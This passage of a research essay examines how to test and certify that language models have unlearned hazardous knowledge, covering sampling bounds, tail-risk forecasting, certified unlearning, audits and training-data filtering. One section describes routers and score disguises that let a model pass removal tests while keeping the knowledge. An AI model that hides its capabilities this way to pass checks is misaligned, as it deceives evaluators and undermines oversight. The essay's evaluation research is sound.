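Clean results are uninformative if the test could not have produced any other result. Yang and Yeung found this problem in an early version of their screen, which ranks a model's results on forgotten facts together with its results on comparison facts that no model had learned.

The strongest possible sign of surviving knowledge is for all the forgotten facts to rank below all the comparison facts. With *m* forgotten and *n* comparison facts, chance alone would produce this order once in

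$$\binom{m+n}{m}$$

times. That fixes the smallest p-value the screen can give. Yang and Yeung were testing up to 20 candidate models at once, so they used a standard correction for multiple tests. If α is the accepted error rate and *K* the number of candidates, the correction lets the screen reject its first candidate only if the p-value is at most α/*K*. The screen can therefore reject something only if

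$$\binom{m+n}{m}\geq\frac{K}{\alpha}$$

With 20 candidates and an error rate of 5 percent, the right-hand side is 400. Four forgotten and four comparison facts give only 70 possible selections, so a model could have remembered every forgotten fact perfectly and still passed. The screen rejected none of the 820 candidates. With 16 comparison facts, there are 4,845 possible selections, and the screen rejected 498 of the same 820.

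The problem was easy to fix by adding comparison facts, which only requires asking more questions, whereas adding forgotten facts would have meant training all the models again. Eight comparison facts would have been enough, since they give 495 selections. Yang and Yeung point out that meeting the condition only makes rejection possible.

### Passing any fixed list of questions

Yang and Yeung's argument that some possible model could pass any finite set of questions applies to testers who see only answers and have no reference model. Such a model can be built by combining one that still has the knowledge, one that never had it, and a router that sends every question on the tester's list to the second model and everything else to the first. The combined model passes the test and still has the knowledge.

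They built a more general router, which sent any text naming a forgotten subject to the base model from before the facts were taught. The screen rejected it in 35 of 45 cases and accepted it in 10. Unexpectedly, the rejections came from a mismatch between the two models behind the router's results. On forgotten facts, the results were exactly those of the base model, but on comparison facts they came from a model that further training had slightly changed. A developer who knew about the mismatch could presumably design a router without it.

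A cruder disguise subtracted 10 from the scores of the tokens in the forgotten answers, which leaves the knowledge untouched but makes those answers very improbable. On its own, the screen accepted these models in 28 of 45 cases because it detects only answers that are too probable.

The argument has a limited scope, as Yang and Yeung acknowledge. It leaves open whether a tester could certify removal by inspecting the weights, restricting which unlearning methods a developer may use, or choosing questions at random. If the tester draws random questions after the developer has handed over the model, they would defeat a router that works from a list, and the rule of three would apply. But they would not defeat a router that recognises the whole subject.

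Whether such a router matters depends on who holds the model. If the router blocks every request about a subject, users of a hosted model cannot reach the knowledge, and that may be all the protection the company wanted. But someone who has downloaded the weights can remove the router.

### Asking the same question many times

A language model normally chooses each token at random, according to the probabilities it calculates, so the same question can get different answers. Many unlearning tests instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so produces only one answer. That answer may be clean even if one in 50 randomly sampled answers would not be.

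Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sample many answers to each question and calculate an exact upper limit on the probability that the next one leaks the forgotten information. If none of *n* answers leaks, the limit is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, as before, but for a single question. For 1,024 clean answers, it is 0.29 percent.

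Partial leaks are harder to bound. If the tester gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, Scholten and colleagues add a margin of

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}$$

to the observed share of answers that leak more than a chosen amount. With 1,024 answers the margin is 3.8 percentage points, about 13 times the limit for a simple yes or no.

Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had altered to forget Harry Potter. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten, but for 38 percent of the questions the upper limit on leakage was above 10 percent. The actual leak rates would be somewhat lower than these limits. They note that the method covers only the exact questions asked, so it resolves doubt about how often the model leaks on those questions but not about whether they were the right ones to ask.

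Reisizadeh and colleagues measure what a persistent user might get. For a yes-or-no judgment, their leak@k is the probability that at least one of *k* answers reveals the forgotten information. If a question leaks with probability *p* each time, then

$$\text{leak@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

They took 200 answers to each question and averaged over all possible groups of *k*, which gives a steadier estimate than a single group. The table shows some of their results for a small Llama model on TOFU, with ordinary random sampling. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. RULE is their own method, which repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds any leaking answers to the forget set.

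| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Reference model | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The second row weakens Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The reference model was never trained on the forgotten authors, yet within 128 attempts it gave an answer that counted as a leak for 62 percent of the questions. TOFU's answers are partly predictable, so many of these "leaks" must be guesses. NPO leaked more than the reference, which suggests that some knowledge remained, and the gap widened from 4 to 12 percentage points as the number of answers grew. BLUR-NPO leaked less than the reference throughout. RULE leaked far less than the reference, so it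 seems to have trained the model to avoid the right answers as well as removing knowledge of them.

A correct answer among 128 attempts is also less useful if the user can't tell which one is correct. They may have no way to check a private address or a laboratory temperature, but someone asking for code that exploits a software flaw can run all 128 attempts. The number of attempts a certificate should allow for therefore depends on how easily a user can check an answer.

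### Forecasting answers too rare to see

Two models can each give 1,000 clean answers even though one came far closer to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to predict failures in much larger samples.

1. For each test request, estimate the probability that the model gives the harmful answer, even if this is one in a million.
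2. Keep the ten requests with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability *p* to the score ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out very small values.
4. Fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed it.
5. Extend the line to estimate the highest probability likely among, say, 100,000 requests.

The line implies that −ln *p* for the worst request falls by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests gets a harmful answer with probability one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 gets one with probability one in 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log *p* has fallen from 6 to 4. Falling by the same factor again takes it to 2.67, a probability of about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 requests. For the worst of 100,000, the forecast is about one in 60. A tester who sampled one answer to each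 of the first 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all settings, the forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

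In most of these experiments, the harmful answer was one specific sentence or keyword. Its probability is easy to calculate, but it leaves out other ways of giving the same information. The forecasts also assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests and that users do not adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues studied models trained to refuse harmful requests, so whether the straight line also holds after unlearning is an open question. Unlearning could lower the probabilities for the tested requests without changing those for others.

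Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, developed a cheaper way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer to a given request. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. If *x*<sub>i</sub> is the *i*th of *k* sampled answers and *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

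$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

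Their results show that a tester who samples one answer per question can miss many leaks. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent produced at least one harmful answer. Ordinary rewording also had large effects. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the same model's probability of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million, but the worst of 25 rewordings raised it to 28 percent. A tester with a very tight bound on the original question's leak rate would have known almost nothing about the leak rate for that rewording.

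For an unlearned model, the developer could perhaps use the original model as the altered version, because it gives the hazardous answers readily. Nobody seems to have reported trying this. The correction becomes unreliable when the two models differ greatly, because a few answers then dominate the sum, and a good unlearning method should produce such a difference on hazardous subjects. The method also requires access to the weights and a reliable way to judge which answers are harmful.

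In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) offer more general tools for estimating and exploring rare outputs, and describe the field as still in its infancy. According to Angell and colleagues, their experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, which is very different from hazardous knowledge.

### Counting clean lymph nodes

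Pathologists face a similar problem. When surgeons remove part of a colon for cancer, they also take out nearby lymph nodes, small glands where spreading tumour cells often lodge. If the pathologist finds no tumour in the nodes examined, it may still be in others. *Assessing the adequacy of lymph node yield for different tumor stages* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2017) reports that 12 nodes are an adequate sample under official guidelines.

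*Accuracy of determining nodal negativity in colorectal cancer* (2003) used data from a chemotherapy trial to estimate how likely a clean result was to be correct, given the number of nodes examined. Gönen and colleagues (2009) developed this idea into the nodal staging score, the probability that a patient whose examined nodes are all clean really has no tumour in any node. Let π be the share of similar patients who have tumour in their nodes, and *F*(*m*) the probability that *m* examined nodes are all clean in such a patient. Then

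$$\text{score}=\frac{1-\pi}{(1-\pi)+\pi F(m)}$$

The difficult part is *F*(*m*), because patients differ. Suppose a quarter of the nodes contain tumour in every affected patient. Twelve examined nodes would then all be clean in 0.75<sup>12</sup>, or 3 percent, of these patients. Now suppose the average is still a quarter, but some patients have tumour in most of their nodes and others in very few. With one plausible spread, a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 3, the formula becomes

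$$F(m)=\frac{3}{3+m}$$

and 12 clean nodes miss the disease in 20 percent of affected patients. If 40 percent of patients are affected, the score falls from 98 to 88 percent. The patients with few affected nodes account for most of the misses, and examining more nodes helps with them only slowly.

The number of nodes required also depends on how common the disease is. In this example, reaching a score of 95 percent takes 4 clean nodes if 10 percent of patients are affected, but 35 if 40 percent are. Wu and colleagues calculate separate minimums for different tumour stages because deeper tumours are more likely to have spread.

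A score for unlearned models would need the same two quantities: the share of earlier models that were found to have kept the capability, and the distribution of failure rates among them. Those rates would probably vary much more than they do among patients. The capability might appear in a tenth of one model's answers and in one of 100,000 of another's, and after many clean answers in a row, most of the remaining risk would come from models like the second. Nobody has collected these data, which would also have to come from models similar to the one under test. Wu and colleagues left out patients who had treatment before surgery, so their score may not apply to such patients, and a score based on models altered with RMU might likewise not apply to models altered with NPO.

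## Can removal be guaranteed without sampling the edge?

A developer can base a claim of removal on how it made the model rather than on how the finished model answers questions. If no step used the hazardous material, or if later steps provably hid its influence, nobody has to find the capability's edge or decide how many questions to ask there.

### Training again without the data

The simplest way to get such a guarantee is to discard the model and train a new one on the original data without the forget set. The new model is then its own reference model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often call this the gold standard, but that it is often too expensive for today's largest models.

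Lizzo and Heck describe SISA, a form of retraining that takes less computation. The developer divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the results. To remove a document's influence, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it. With 20 shards, that takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain all the models.

But hazardous knowledge is unlikely to be confined to one shard. Fifty documents scattered at random would fall in 18 or 19 of the 20 shards on average, so the developer would save very little. Lizzo and Heck consider SISA rarely practical for large language models because it needs a special training process and much more storage. It also doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

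### A statistical guarantee

In certified unlearning, the developer alters the existing model and proves that the result is hard to distinguish from a model made without the forget set. Let *U* be the unlearned model and *R* a model made without the forget set. Both are random, because training and unlearning involve random choices. Under the definition used by Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, a method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for any set *S* of possible models,

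$$\Pr[U\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R\in S]+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[R\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U\in S]+\delta$$

If ε and δ are both zero, the two kinds of model are statistically identical, as they are after retraining from scratch. With ε = 1, a property can be at most about 2.7 times as likely in one as in the other, plus the small allowance δ. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak.

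*S* can be any set of models a tester could pick out, such as those that regain a capability within 1,000 steps of retraining. If 2 percent of models trained without the forget set would regain the capability that quickly, then at ε = 1 at most about 5.4 percent of unlearned models would. The guarantee therefore covers every test, including tests nobody has thought of, which no finite set of questions can do.

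The definition does not require the unlearned model to be useful. A procedure that ignored its input and always returned the same blank model would satisfy it, so the developer has to show separately that the unlearned model still works.

### Hiding the forget set with noise

Koloskova and colleagues' main method combines ordinary training with random noise.

1. Treat the model's weights as one long list and, if necessary, scale them down so that the list has a length of at most *C*<sub>0</sub>.
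2. Calculate a gradient from a batch of retain data and limit its length to *C*<sub>1</sub>.
3. Use the gradient to adjust the weights by a small step and, in one version, shrink all the weights as well.
4. Add independent random noise to every weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the chosen ε and δ are reached, then train on the retain set without noise to restore accuracy.

The forget set can influence only the starting weights, because every later step uses retain data alone. Step 1 limits how far those weights can lie from the weights of a model that never saw the forget set, and the noise hides the remaining difference. Without the shrinking, *T* noisy steps at learning rate γ give the guarantee if the variance of the noise in each step is

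$$\sigma^2=\frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,T}\,\big(C_0+C_1\gamma T\big)^2$$

Halving ε doubles the size of the noise. Koloskova and colleagues set ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 and tested networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights on small images. The forget set was a random tenth of the data. The larger network took 10 passes through the retain data to reach 40 percent accuracy, compared with 18 for retraining from scratch. Reaching 50 percent took 23 passes instead of 30.

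They also tried a bigger network, ResNet-18, but applied unlearning only to the last few layers. The other layers had been trained on public images that did not include the forget set, so they needed no unlearning. Compared with retraining, this saved about 10 percent on one image dataset and 6 percent on another.

A language model with 8 billion weights is 400,000 times as large as the 20,000-weight network. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes harder to use as the number of weights grows, because it adds noise to every weight. The simplest certified method adds all its noise at once. At the same ε and δ, and measured as vectors, the noise would be about 1,400 times as long as the weights in the small network and about 870,000 times as long in the language model. Spreading the noise over many steps reduces the amount added at each step, but Yang and Yeung conclude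 that existing certified guarantees do not carry over to language models in which all the weights change.

Even in small networks, it is unclear how much of the original model survives. In one run that Koloskova and colleagues describe, the settings imply that each noisy step halves the original weights. After 30 steps, those weights would be less than a billionth of their original size and far smaller than the added noise. Koloskova and colleagues attribute the fast recovery afterwards to useful information left in the model. By this arithmetic, hardly any can have remained, so the noise may just have provided a better starting point for training.

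*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) makes a related argument about a variant that limits the length of the weights at every step. That variant's guarantee holds for any two starting points, even random ones. If the variant reliably produced an accurate model faster than retraining, it would therefore do almost as well from random weights, which would make it a faster way to retrain. A method with a guarantee this strong therefore cannot reliably be both accurate and faster than retraining.

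### When only the forget set is available

Koloskova and colleagues' method needs the retain data. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model usually lacks it, and may have only the model and a list of things to remove. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that no method can give a useful guarantee from these alone for every way of training a model.

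Their simplest example is a program that learns a cut-off by returning the smallest number with a positive label. Suppose the numbers labelled positive are 3, 5 and 9 in one dataset and 3, 8 and 9 in another. Both produce the model "3". Retraining without the 3 would give 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. The unlearning method receives the same model and the same request to forget the 3 both times, so it cannot determine which answer is right.

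Now suppose *N* datasets produce the same model but need clearly different models after the same deletion. Let *u* be the largest probability that a correctly retrained model falls outside the region of models that suits its dataset. When δ = 0, the unlearned model must land in each region with probability at least *e*<sup>−ε</sup>(1 − *u*). The regions don't overlap, so these probabilities add up to at most 1:

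$$N e^{-\varepsilon}(1-u)\le 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon\ge \ln N+\ln(1-u)$$

With 1,000 such datasets and *u* = 5 percent, ε must be at least 6.9, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 950. Radić and colleagues prove a more general version and show that no finite ε is enough for the support vector machine, a standard classifier.

The result depends on the training method having discarded information that the deletion later requires, so it would not apply to a model that stored its whole training set. For the cut-off program, suppose there are 1,000 examples drawn from a million possible numbers. Radić and colleagues construct a case in which the ordinary model holds about 10 bits of information about its data, but supporting the deletion of up to 100 examples takes roughly 1,000 bits.

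They have not worked out what their bounds imply for modern neural networks, which memorise much of their training data anyway. They also accept that forgetting from the forget set alone can work in favourable cases, or when something stands in for the missing data. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that any proof that a method works has to depend on the particular training algorithm, even if the method itself ignores how the model was trained.

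### Auditing a claimed guarantee

A proof can also fail because its assumptions do not hold for the model. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) presents a way to check for this.

1. Divide the data that might be forgotten into batches.
2. Choose half the batches at random, train a model on them and the retain set, and then unlearn them. The model never sees the other half.
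3. Examine the unlearned model and guess which batches it once learned from.
4. Repeat many times, and calculate how large ε must be to explain the number of correct guesses.

With just two batches, an auditor who has to say which one the model learned from can be right with a probability of at most

$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{1+e^{2\varepsilon}}$$

when δ = 0. An auditor who is truly right 99 percent of the time has therefore shown that ε is at least 2.3. Using more batches makes it possible to prove much larger values.

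The table shows results for a small image classifier when the forget set was a random tenth of the training data. The last two methods also trained on the retain set.

| Method | Is there a proof? | ε is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Model clipping, a variant of Koloskova and colleagues' method | Yes | about 0 |
| Hessian-based unlearning | Only for models with a simpler, convex error function | 142.5 |
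| Training further on the retain set | No | 81.5 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | No | 79.5 |

Of the three methods that failed, the Hessian-based one did worst, although it was the only one backed by a proof. The classifier did not meet the proof's assumption, and the audit exposed this. Accuracy would have been a much weaker warning for the method that only trained the model further, because that model recognised 59 percent of the forgotten pictures and 53 percent of pictures it had never seen.

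An audit can refute a guarantee but not prove one, because a better auditor might have guessed more batches correctly. On a simple problem with a convex error function, the more successful of two auditors found a lower bound of about 2.5 for a method proven to have an ε of at most 10, so the true value could lie anywhere between the two. On a model trained on Shakespeare's plays, the lower bound for gradient ascent was 0.17, but nobody has proved that its true ε is that low.

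The audit's main version also requires δ = 0 and many repeated runs. For the certified methods, the auditors needed 50 runs of training and unlearning for each of 20 choices of batches, and 100 more to measure the result. Those 1,100 runs would be too expensive for a large language model.

Repeated runs also test the procedure, not the particular model a developer wants to release, so an outsider has to trust that the developer followed the procedure. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that a dishonest developer could forge evidence that a model satisfies this kind of definition, even when the definition demands exact equality with retraining.

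### Why forgetting documents is not forgetting a capability

All these guarantees cover only the influence of training examples listed for removal. Suppose 1,000 documents explain a hazardous procedure and the developer finds 900. Even a perfect method, with ε and δ both zero, would produce a model trained on the other 100, so the model may still be able to explain the procedure even though the guarantee holds.

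Bogen and colleagues distinguish information that appears in the training data from latent information, which a model derives by combining what it learned. A developer can delete documents but has no comparable way to delete a pattern that runs through many of them. Their clearest example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on permissively licensed pictures. Those pictures included people's own photographs from Disney World, and the model can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse.

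They give a similar example for hazardous knowledge. The formulas of toxic molecules can be derived from high school chemistry, but a developer who removed all of it would remove far too much.

Users can also supply the missing information themselves. Someone who already has a recipe for a dangerous compound may need only an explanation of one reaction, which a model can often give from ordinary chemistry. Bogen and colleagues conclude that safety in such cases depends on more than the model. They advise policymakers to ask for reasonable best efforts rather than expect a model that can do everything except one forbidden thing.

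### Guarantees about what a model outputs

Some researchers try to prove something about a model's answers instead. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, build two rough statistical models of the data, called proxies. One describes all the data and the other describes the retain set. The difference between their predictions gives an estimate of how forgetting should change the original model's scores. For an input *x* and a possible answer *y*, the corrected model is

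$$\log q(y\mid x)=\ell_y(x)+\eta\,\big[\log \hat p_r(y\mid x)-\log \hat p(y\mid x)\big]-\zeta(x)$$

where ℓ<sub>y</sub> is the original score, *p̂*<sub>r</sub> and *p̂* are the retain proxy and the full proxy, η sets the strength of the correction, and ζ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

They prove that the corrected model is, on average, no further from the ideal answers than the original was. They measure distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The proof has two conditions. The correction must not exceed a maximum strength, which a short calculation can estimate, and the retain proxy must describe the ideal answers better than the full proxy does. The second condition sometimes failed in their experiments, and a developer can check only part of it.

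The method worked well on image classifiers. In one test, a model had to forget pictures of aeroplanes within a broader class of vehicles, and its divergence from a retrained model on those pictures fell from 5.0 to 0.48 nats. Two independently retrained models differed by only 0.01 nats, so the corrected model was much closer to a retrained one than before but still easy to distinguish from it.

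Average error over inputs is a poor way to certify that a rare hazard is gone. If one request in a million is hazardous, a model could be wrong by 10 nats on every hazardous request and add only 0.00001 nats to the average.

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, have a bound that they can calculate for real language models, with up to 7 billion weights. It limits how often the model's top choice for the next token is correct in the forgotten text:

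$$\text{EM}-\text{EM}_{\perp}\le C\sqrt{\text{HSIC}}$$

Here EM is the share of forgotten tokens that the model predicts correctly from the text before them, and EM<sub>⊥</sub> is the share it would predict correctly by guessing common words. HSIC measures how strongly the model's activations depend on the next token, and is zero if the two are independent. *C* is larger when small changes in the activations can change the prediction. The unlearning method, PINT, trains the model to make HSIC small.

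This work is unusual because it calculates a limit at a realistic scale, but the limit applies only to reproducing listed text. A model could fail to continue a virology paper word for word and still explain the paper's findings. The limit also covers only the most probable token, so it does not rule out leaks when a user samples many answers. Anyone who retrained the model would have to calculate the limit again.

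### Filtering as a guarantee of provenance

A developer who filters hazardous documents out before training can guarantee that the model did not learn from the documents the filter removed. This guarantee requires no proof about noise, and the method works at any scale where the developer can run the filter.

The guarantee doesn't cover documents the filter missed, and a developer would normally estimate their number by sampling. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen documents that passed the filter and find no hazardous ones. By the rule of three, up to 0.1 percent of the remaining documents could still be hazardous, or 100,000 in a collection of 100 million.

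Reviewers can do better by concentrating on documents that barely passed the filter. If the filter scores each document and removes those above a cut-off, the edge has an exact position, unlike the edge of an unlearned capability. But a hazardous document could still score far below the cut-off, perhaps because it is in a language the filter handles badly.

A few filtering misses may not matter much. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which studies filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, reports that filtering can tolerate labelling errors if the developer trains with enough computing power. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that the same experiments covered models with up to 1.8 billion weights, and that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in the larger models.

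Filtering is also limited by what a model can infer from the documents that remain. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted long retraining on biology papers. They suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small share of documents. They also found that filtering did not give the same lasting protection against toxic language or attempts to comply with harmful requests. A hazardous capability probably includes both precise facts and general skill, and a filter may keep out the facts but cannot keep out the skill.

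### What developers have said

OpenAI wrote in the model card for its gpt-oss models that "we filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training", especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity (quoted in Fortune, 2025). But its main evidence for releasing the models was its worst-case training experiment, which is more informative than the filter alone because it tests the result.

On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes using a classifier to find and remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. It says one reason to filter data before training is that unlearning is difficult, and cites Deeb and Roger's results.

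The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left viral genomes out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes that further training on those genomes can improve some of the model's hazardous abilities, but that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering, since there is no unfiltered version to compare it with.

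xAI describes other safeguards. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company trained the model on a general-purpose collection of data, then on examples of correct refusals, and added filters on users' requests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports tests of what that model can do in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Refusals and request filters can protect a hosted model, but they don't support a claim that the knowledge is absent.

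Outsiders can check very little of this. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in their account of the project for EleutherAI that developers who report filtering for safety do not describe their methods. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers, told Fortune that companies keep their training data secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks. A guarantee of provenance depends on the records behind it, so to check one, an outsider would need to see the filter, the documents it removed and an estimate of how many it missed.

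### Comparison with examining a whole margin

Mohs surgery works well because the surgeon sees nearly the whole margin and the tumour usually grows as one connected mass. Retraining and certified unlearning provide even more complete coverage, because their guarantees apply to every possible test and do not depend on anyone recognising residue.

The counterpart of a connected tumour would be a capability that comes entirely from documents on the developer's list. Knowledge of an invented birthday or a measurement reported in a single paper nearly fits this description. Retraining without the documents removes such facts from a model roughly as Mohs surgery removes a compact skin cancer, and they could then reappear mainly through a lucky guess. The ability to plan and troubleshoot a laboratory procedure does not fit, because it draws on textbooks, ordinary research papers and general reasoning.

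Mohs surgeons also have a map that shows them where to cut next. If a developer tests a filtered model and finds that it still has a hazardous ability, the test does not show which documents the model learned it from. The developer may have to guess how to widen the filter and then train again.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes methods that come closer to producing a specimen. They confine hazardous knowledge to a small, known part of the weights during training, so that the developer can cut that part out before release. A tester could then examine both the removed part and the remaining model. But the developer has to plan the removal before training starts, and the tester still has to check whether some of the knowledge ended up in other weights.
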